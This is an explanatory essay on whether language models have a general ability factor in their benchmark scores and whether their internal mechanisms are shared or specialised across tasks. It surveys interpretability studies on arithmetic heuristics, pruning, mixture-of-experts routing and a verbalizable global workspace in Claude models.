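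A general factor can appear in test scores without any general ability. Suppose many companies each build a switched system from three separately trained models, for translation, chess and travel. A company with more money tends to have a better model of each kind. If differences in budget add four times as much variance to each score as luck with the individual model does, any two of the scores correlate at 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, and the first component accounts for 87% of the variance. Yet the three models in each system share no weights, and training one does not improve the others.

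Real language models differ in this way. Newer ones tend to have been trained with more computing power and data, and to be better at nearly everything. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, warns in *Benchmark scores are well correlated* that pooling models released years apart raises the correlations for this reason. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary in a school with pupils of all ages, because older children tend to have bigger feet and know more words.

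Krakauer tried to correct for this by removing the part of each score that a model's release date predicts. The average correlation between the five tests was then 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Steady improvement over time therefore doesn't fully explain the general factor. But release date is a poor substitute for computing power, since a large and a small model can come out on the same day. Also, people in a psychological study are roughly independent cases, but the models are not, because they train on overlapping collections of internet text and their developers know the benchmarks and work to improve on them.

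Krakauer also argues that the general factor has been breaking up as models specialise. On four tests, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024. Krakauer accepts that four models are too few to confirm a change. After removing the general component, he finds that seven of the ten remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24, and reads this as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor. But when five scores contribute about equally to the first component, their remainders must nearly cancel out, which makes the average correlation between them about −1/4 regardless of the models. The signs are therefore less informative than the pattern of which tests still correlated positively, which included competition mathematics with graduate-level science, and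 school arithmetic with programming.

### A second dimension

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks at a wider range of benchmarks. The first component accounts for about half the variance and has positive weights on the main benchmarks. A second, barely significant component separates models good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks from models good at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this second component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were from OpenAI.

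The article uses this to compare two possible explanations for the first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise them all together. In a "contingent" world, every ability needs separate work, and models improve at everything because customers want everything and developers pay for it. The author considers the second component weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a by-product. A better test, the author suggests, would be to find a benchmark of something unusual that no developer has prepared for and see whether scores on it follow the first component. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what the models have trained on.

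The number of factors found depends on the method. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts Ilić and Gignac's single factor with a 2023 study by Ryan Burnell and colleagues, which found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. It argues that such analyses need a set of tests that covers most of the relevant abilities. Psychologists took decades to assemble one for people, and the right set for AI may be different. Experiments that change one model's training are more informative than any of these correlations. The earlier experiments on mathematics showed that the same training can make one model better at a task and another model worse at it.

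### What uneven profiles add

A strong general factor is compatible with very uneven abilities, because correlations ignore average levels. Suppose three models and a person take two tests.

| | Competition mathematics | Counting objects in pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 70 | 10 |
| Model 2 | 80 | 15 |
| Model 3 | 90 | 20 |
| Person | 20 | 98 |

Among the three models, the two tests correlate perfectly, so a single number can rank them. But all three are excellent at mathematics and very poor at counting, and adding the person to the sample lowers the correlation from 1 to −0.93. A factor that ranks language models well may therefore be useless for comparing them with people.

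Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into one capabilities index, and *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* tries to place people on the same scale. Some benchmarks are very easy for people but hard for models, so no single order of difficulty fits both, and the paper uses four dimensions of skill instead of one. Even among models, Dhar and colleagues found that those with higher scores on Chollet's ARC puzzles did not necessarily do better on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer.

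A single index can also mislead readers about the size of differences in ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares Epoch's index to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in ability as a rise from 115 to 130. The size of these differences depends on the assumptions used to build the scale.

The general factor is still useful for measurement. A new model that does well on a few benchmarks will probably do well on others of the kind that went into the analysis. But a factor can only reflect abilities in which the models differ. When every leading model was still failing at the games in ARC-AGI-3, the scores barely varied, so the benchmark would have contributed almost nothing to a general factor. An analysis of the other tests would have given no sign that the models lacked this ability.

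## Inside a network that does many tasks, is there one mechanism or many?

Test scores can't show whether the abilities behind them share any parts. But researchers can read every number inside a neural network, change any of them and run the network on the same question again, which psychologists have never been able to do with people.

### Finding the parts and switching them off

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer the token has an activation, a list of thousands of numbers that holds what the model has computed so far. Attention heads add information from earlier tokens. Each neuron responds to a certain pattern in the activation and adds its own fixed list of numbers to it.

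A feature is a property, such as "this text is in French", that the network represents as a direction in the space of activations. The dot product of an activation with that direction gives the feature's strength. But finding a feature doesn't prove that the network uses it, so researchers also intervene. In ablation, they switch a part off and see which tasks the network does worse on. In activation patching, they replace a part's activation with the one it had on a different question. If the network's answer moves towards the other question's answer, the part helps produce the answer.

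A circuit is a set of parts that together do most of the work on a task. One way to check a proposed circuit is its faithfulness:

F = (s_circuit − s_none) / (s_all − s_none)

Here s_all is the score of the whole network, s_circuit is the score when researchers replace the activation of every part outside the circuit with its average, and s_none is the score when they do this to all the parts. If s_all = 1, s_circuit = 0.9 and s_none = 0.2, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.7/0.8, or about 0.88.

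### Arithmetic by many small rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) used these methods to find out how four language models answer questions like "226 − 68 =" in a single step. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where neurons in the second half of the network produce the answer. This circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96. It needed only about 200 neurons, or 1.5%, in each of the later layers.

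Most of those neurons follow simple rules. One responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and makes every answer in that range more likely. Others respond to features such as the first number being even. The effects of these rules add up, and together they determine the answer. For example, if one neuron adds a point to every number from 150 to 180, another to every number ending in 8, and a third to every number from 140 to 165, only 158 gets all three points.

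The researchers sorted 91% of the important neurons into types of rule. When they switched off one type, accuracy on the sums it applied to fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other sums fell less. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer whose rules fitted a particular sum reduced accuracy to almost zero, while switching off random neurons reduced it much less. This is strong evidence that the rules produce the answers. Nikankin and colleagues call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics", which is between memorising sums and following a general procedure.

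The rules in this bag are smaller than tasks. Each applies to many arithmetic problems, and more than half of the neurons important for one operation were also important for at least one other. The rules are therefore more like Thomson's bonds than like a mechanism dedicated to subtraction. On average, more rules applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, but they gave the correct answer slightly less support. A shortage of applicable rules was therefore not usually the cause of its errors.

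The models had little opportunity to use the method children learn. Each number up to a certain size was a single token, so the models had no separate digits to carry between, and they had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. The researchers also chose which types of rule to look for, so they may have missed patterns that people don't easily recognise.

### Good predictions without the underlying law

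Arithmetic has a known procedure that the models failed to learn. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked a similar question about physics. Johannes Kepler could predict planets' positions, but Isaac Newton's laws explained the orbits and applied to many other things. The researchers trained a network with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems, using only the positions of the planets and the sun. It predicted new orbits with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

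They then tested whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation, F = G m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They fine-tuned the network to predict forces in our solar system, giving it 1% of the true values, and it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test, they fine-tuned it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which makes no physical sense and ignores distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities produced the correct law every time.

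Part of the larger test may be unfair to the network. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so that mass, one of the quantities in the formula, is hard to infer from the planet's positions. A program that searches for a formula to match poor predictions may also fit their errors. Both objections are weaker for our own solar system, where the network had been given some of the true forces.

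The study also includes a more general test that doesn't depend on a particular formula. The researchers fine-tune a network on many small, artificial data sets in which the answer depends only on the true state of the world, such as the arrangement of pieces in the board game Othello. One score measures whether the network then gives the same answer for different sequences of moves that lead to the same board, and a second measures whether it gives different answers for different boards. Networks trained to predict Othello moves predicted legal moves about 90% of the time. But a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, scored about the same on the first measure with this training as without it (about 0.70), and lower on the second (0.62 compared with 0.84), when both versions were fine-tuned on the same small data sets.

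The networks seem to have learned just enough to predict the next move. When the researchers fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, it often put some pieces in the wrong place but still arrived at the correct set of legal moves. Networks that did better on the general test also learned new tasks about the board more easily, such as judging which player had more pieces. Learning only what the original task requires may be one reason transfer can be weak even when a model is excellent at that task. But all these networks learned from a single kind of data, so they had no other task that could have rewarded a deeper understanding.

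### Skills as separate units

In 2023 Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed that networks learn discrete skills, and that some of these are useful far more often than others. Suppose each prediction needs one skill, and the share of predictions that need skill k is

p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

where α is a positive number. If a network learns the most common skills first, the share of predictions it can't handle after n skills falls roughly as n^−α. For α = 1, this share is 5.8% after 10 skills, 0.6% after 100 and 0.06% after 1,000. A network could therefore improve smoothly on average even though it learned each skill suddenly. They observed this in an artificial task with many separate parts, and suggested that language models may learn in a similar way.

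The theory explains how a collection of narrow skills could make models improve steadily as they get larger, but other theories can predict the same curve, so steady improvement is only weak evidence for this one. Networks also don't necessarily keep such skills separate. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) suggests that they behave as if they did because they learn common skills much faster than rare ones. Skills that are equally common would not separate in this way.

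The 2023 model also treated skills as independent. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) instead uses an artificial task in which one skill can be built from four simpler ones. The input is a string of 64 zeros and ones. Each simple skill is to determine whether the number of ones in a fixed set of four positions is odd or even. The combined skill is to do the same for all sixteen positions in the four sets.

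The researchers trained 40 networks on the combined skill alone, and none learned it within two billion examples. Of 40 networks also trained on the simple skills, 27 learned it, usually within 200 million examples, although only a fifth of their examples were of the combined skill. The combined skill is hard to learn alone because a network that uses only 15 of the 16 relevant positions still does no better than guessing. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions from 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose the four that each simple skill uses. Once a network has learned the simple skills, it only needs to combine their four answers.

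This is a clear case in which a narrow skill needs broad training. If many valuable skills are like this, engineers can't always build a specialist by training it only on its own job. But the task is deliberately extreme, as Michaud and colleagues point out, and self-driving cars don't need training on a broad collection of text.

### Cutting out a skill

Another way to make a narrow system is to train a general one and remove what it doesn't need, which would be easy if each skill had its own neurons. To test whether each skill does, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two separate families of the artificial skills, then tried to keep the combined skill from one family and remove the one from the other. They switched off neurons in order, starting with those that mattered least to the skill they wanted to keep. After cutting as many neurons as possible, they could often still recover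 some of the unwanted skill. How much the two skills overlapped depended on the random numbers each network started with.

They got better results by reorganising the network before cutting. They continued training on the skill they wanted and added a penalty to the loss:

λ × Σ_g √(Σ_{i ∈ g} θ_i²)

The inner sum covers one neuron's weights, the outer sum covers all neurons, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty pushes the network to leave whole neurons unused. In the networks they show, they could then remove more neurons, and the unwanted skill did not come back.

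The researchers also tried to turn a real language model, Llama-3.2-1B, into a small specialist in predicting Python code. Cutting neurons and then retraining on Python was more efficient than training a small model from scratch or training one to imitate a larger model. But after some retraining, cutting neurons at random worked about as well as cutting those that seemed least important for Python, so the method had not found a separate set of Python neurons. The researchers didn't test whether the smaller models had lost their other skills, and a better way of choosing neurons might have worked.

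Skills can share neurons without sharing a mechanism. Suppose a network represents two skills with the signals a and b, and stores a + b in one neuron and a − b in another. Half the sum of the two values is a, and half the difference is b, so the signals don't interfere. Removing either neuron still damages both skills. So when researchers can't remove one skill without damaging another, that makes narrow systems harder to build, but it is only weak evidence for the compact view.

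### Networks with built-in experts

Some networks have separate parts by design. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains several small networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. If the router picks experts 3 and 5 and gives them weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the layer's output is 0.7 × E₃(x) + 0.3 × E₅(x), where x is the activation and E₃(x) and E₅(x) are the two experts' outputs. This saves computing power because the model can have many more parameters than it uses for any one token.

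The experts mostly do not specialize by subject, with one for chemistry and another for French. In 2024, Albert Jiang and colleagues at Mistral AI examined their model Mixtral, which has eight experts in each of 32 layers. For each token, the router picks two experts per layer. That gives 28 possible pairs in each layer and about 10^46 possible routes through the network. They found no obvious difference between the experts chosen for biology, philosophy and mathematics papers. Routing depended more on the form of the text, such as the indentation of computer code.

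Experts can specialise more than this. In OLMoE, also from 2024, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues used 64 experts per layer and found that some handled much more computer code or scientific writing than others. Goldfeder and colleagues allowed that a broad system might match specialists by routing inputs to different weights. Mixtral shows that such routing doesn't have to follow the boundaries between subjects, so a model's experts don't necessarily specialise in the tasks people care about.

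### Parts that several tasks share

Small networks are easier to understand completely. In 2019 Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves at each step, to each perform 20 tasks like those neuroscientists give monkeys. A task might require the network to look towards a light, look away from it, or wait before doing either. Groups of neurons specialised in mental operations rather than whole tasks, so switching off one group worsened performance on the tasks that needed its operation.

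The networks also represented some tasks as combinations of others. The activity for "wait, then look away" was close to the activity for "wait, then look towards", plus that for "look away", minus that for "look towards". Laura Driscoll, Krishna Shenoy and David Sussillo later found that when different tasks required a network to remember a direction, it reused the same ring of stable states. The input moves the network's activity to a point on the ring, and the activity stays there. Networks could also learn new tasks quickly by rearranging patterns like this one.

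A language model shares parts in a similar way. Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced circuits in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model. When asked in English, French or Chinese for the opposite of "small", the model used many of the same features for smallness and for opposites, and separate features to put the answer into the right language. It added numbers along two paths, one for the approximate size of the result and one for its last digit. Narrow rules like these can also be shared between tasks, since the same addition features were active when the model predicted numbers in tables and citations that nobody had presented as sums.

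### A common workspace

The strongest evidence of sharing came in July 2026 from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, also at Anthropic. They looked for representations of concepts that a model could put into words if asked. For each layer ℓ, they measured how a small change in the activation h_ℓ affects the final activations at the same and later positions, and averaged this over a thousand texts:

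J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and then applying the model's usual last step gives a list of words the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. In the middle layers, about 25 words are typically active at once, and they account for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activations.

Reasoning depends heavily on these few words. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 has "spider" active in its middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" there changed the answer from 8 to 6. In another experiment, the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the same way.

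| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name an author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | In Spanish | In Spanish |
| Say whether another language interrupts it | Yes | Yes |

So several different tasks use one shared representation, while routine tasks that need the same information get it some other way. Ablation gave a similar result. Switching off the ten most active words at each position, over a wide range of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions like the one about the spider to nearly zero. It had almost no effect on answering multiple-choice questions, judging whether a text was positive, or finding an answer in a passage. Accuracy on school mathematics fell much less when the model could write out its working, probably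 because the intermediate results were then in the text.

This is a plausible mechanism for combining skills. If one circuit identifies the spider and another stores how many legs animals have, the second can use the first one's result even if nobody connected the two in advance. The same holds for calculations. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 became active in that order at successive depths, though each step might still rely on a collection of separate rules.

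But the workspace is less universal than these examples suggest. To test whether many circuits can read the same representation, Gurnee and colleagues replaced one country, month, animal or number with another in 16 kinds of question. The answer changed as expected in 76 of 192 cases, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. The model may do simple arithmetic outside the workspace, or the method may miss how the model represents numbers, since the method can only find concepts named by a single token. They also found no clearly separate modules outside the workspace. Their main results come from their own company's models, although Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights.

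### Specialists and a common network in the brain

The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache helped to develop. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they explain that the theory describes the brain as a collection of specialised, largely independent processors for functions such as vision, language and movement. A widespread network, densest in the frontal, parietal and temporal cortex, lets these processors share information and work together on new tasks. Dehaene and Naccache see close parallels with the findings in Claude, but they expect the brain's workspace to have dedicated neurons, whereas the model's is spread over ordinary ones.

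Independent evidence suggests that the brain has both specialized and shared parts. Some regions respond mainly to one kind of input, such as faces, while a set of frontal and parietal regions, which John Duncan called the multiple-demand system, becomes more active as almost any task gets harder. In 2010 Alexandra Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues found that patients with more damage to these shared regions had lost more of their ability to solve unfamiliar problems, while damage elsewhere did not predict this loss. This fits a shared system better than a collection of specialized regions, although a region that many tasks use could still contain many different circuits.

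### How much depends on size?

Most of the evidence for narrow parts comes from small or old models, while much of the evidence for shared parts comes from large, recent ones. The network that predicted orbits had 109 million weights, and the Python specialist started from a model with about a billion. The models with a workspace are much larger commercial models. Larger models may therefore share more parts across tasks, but the studies also differed in their methods and in what they looked for.

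Comparisons between related models give some evidence that sharing grows with size. Anthropic found that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests of two-step questions, swapping the unspoken concept changed the answer as expected in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% for the larger Sonnet 4.5. The figure was also 70% for Opus 4.5, so the trend may level off. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether much smaller models have a workspace.

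Larger models still seem to use the narrow rules, though. Nikankin and colleagues found them in Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, and switching off the relevant rules harmed both models. Larger models may keep their narrow parts and connect them better.

The findings fit a mixture of the compact and ensemble views better than either view alone. Nobody has found a single method inside a network that does every task, as the strictest compact view requires. But the parts are often smaller than tasks and serve several of them, which doesn't fit an ensemble with a separate solver for each domain. A workspace that many circuits can read also has a function that a list of the circuits would leave out. The compact view could still be right about learning, because one general method, gradient descent, produced every part of these networks.

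A direct test of the effect of size would apply one method to a series of models that differ only in size. Researchers could give each model long sums with separate digits and check whether, at some size, a procedure for carrying replaces the bag of rules. They could then measure the workspace in the same models to see whether it changes at the same size.
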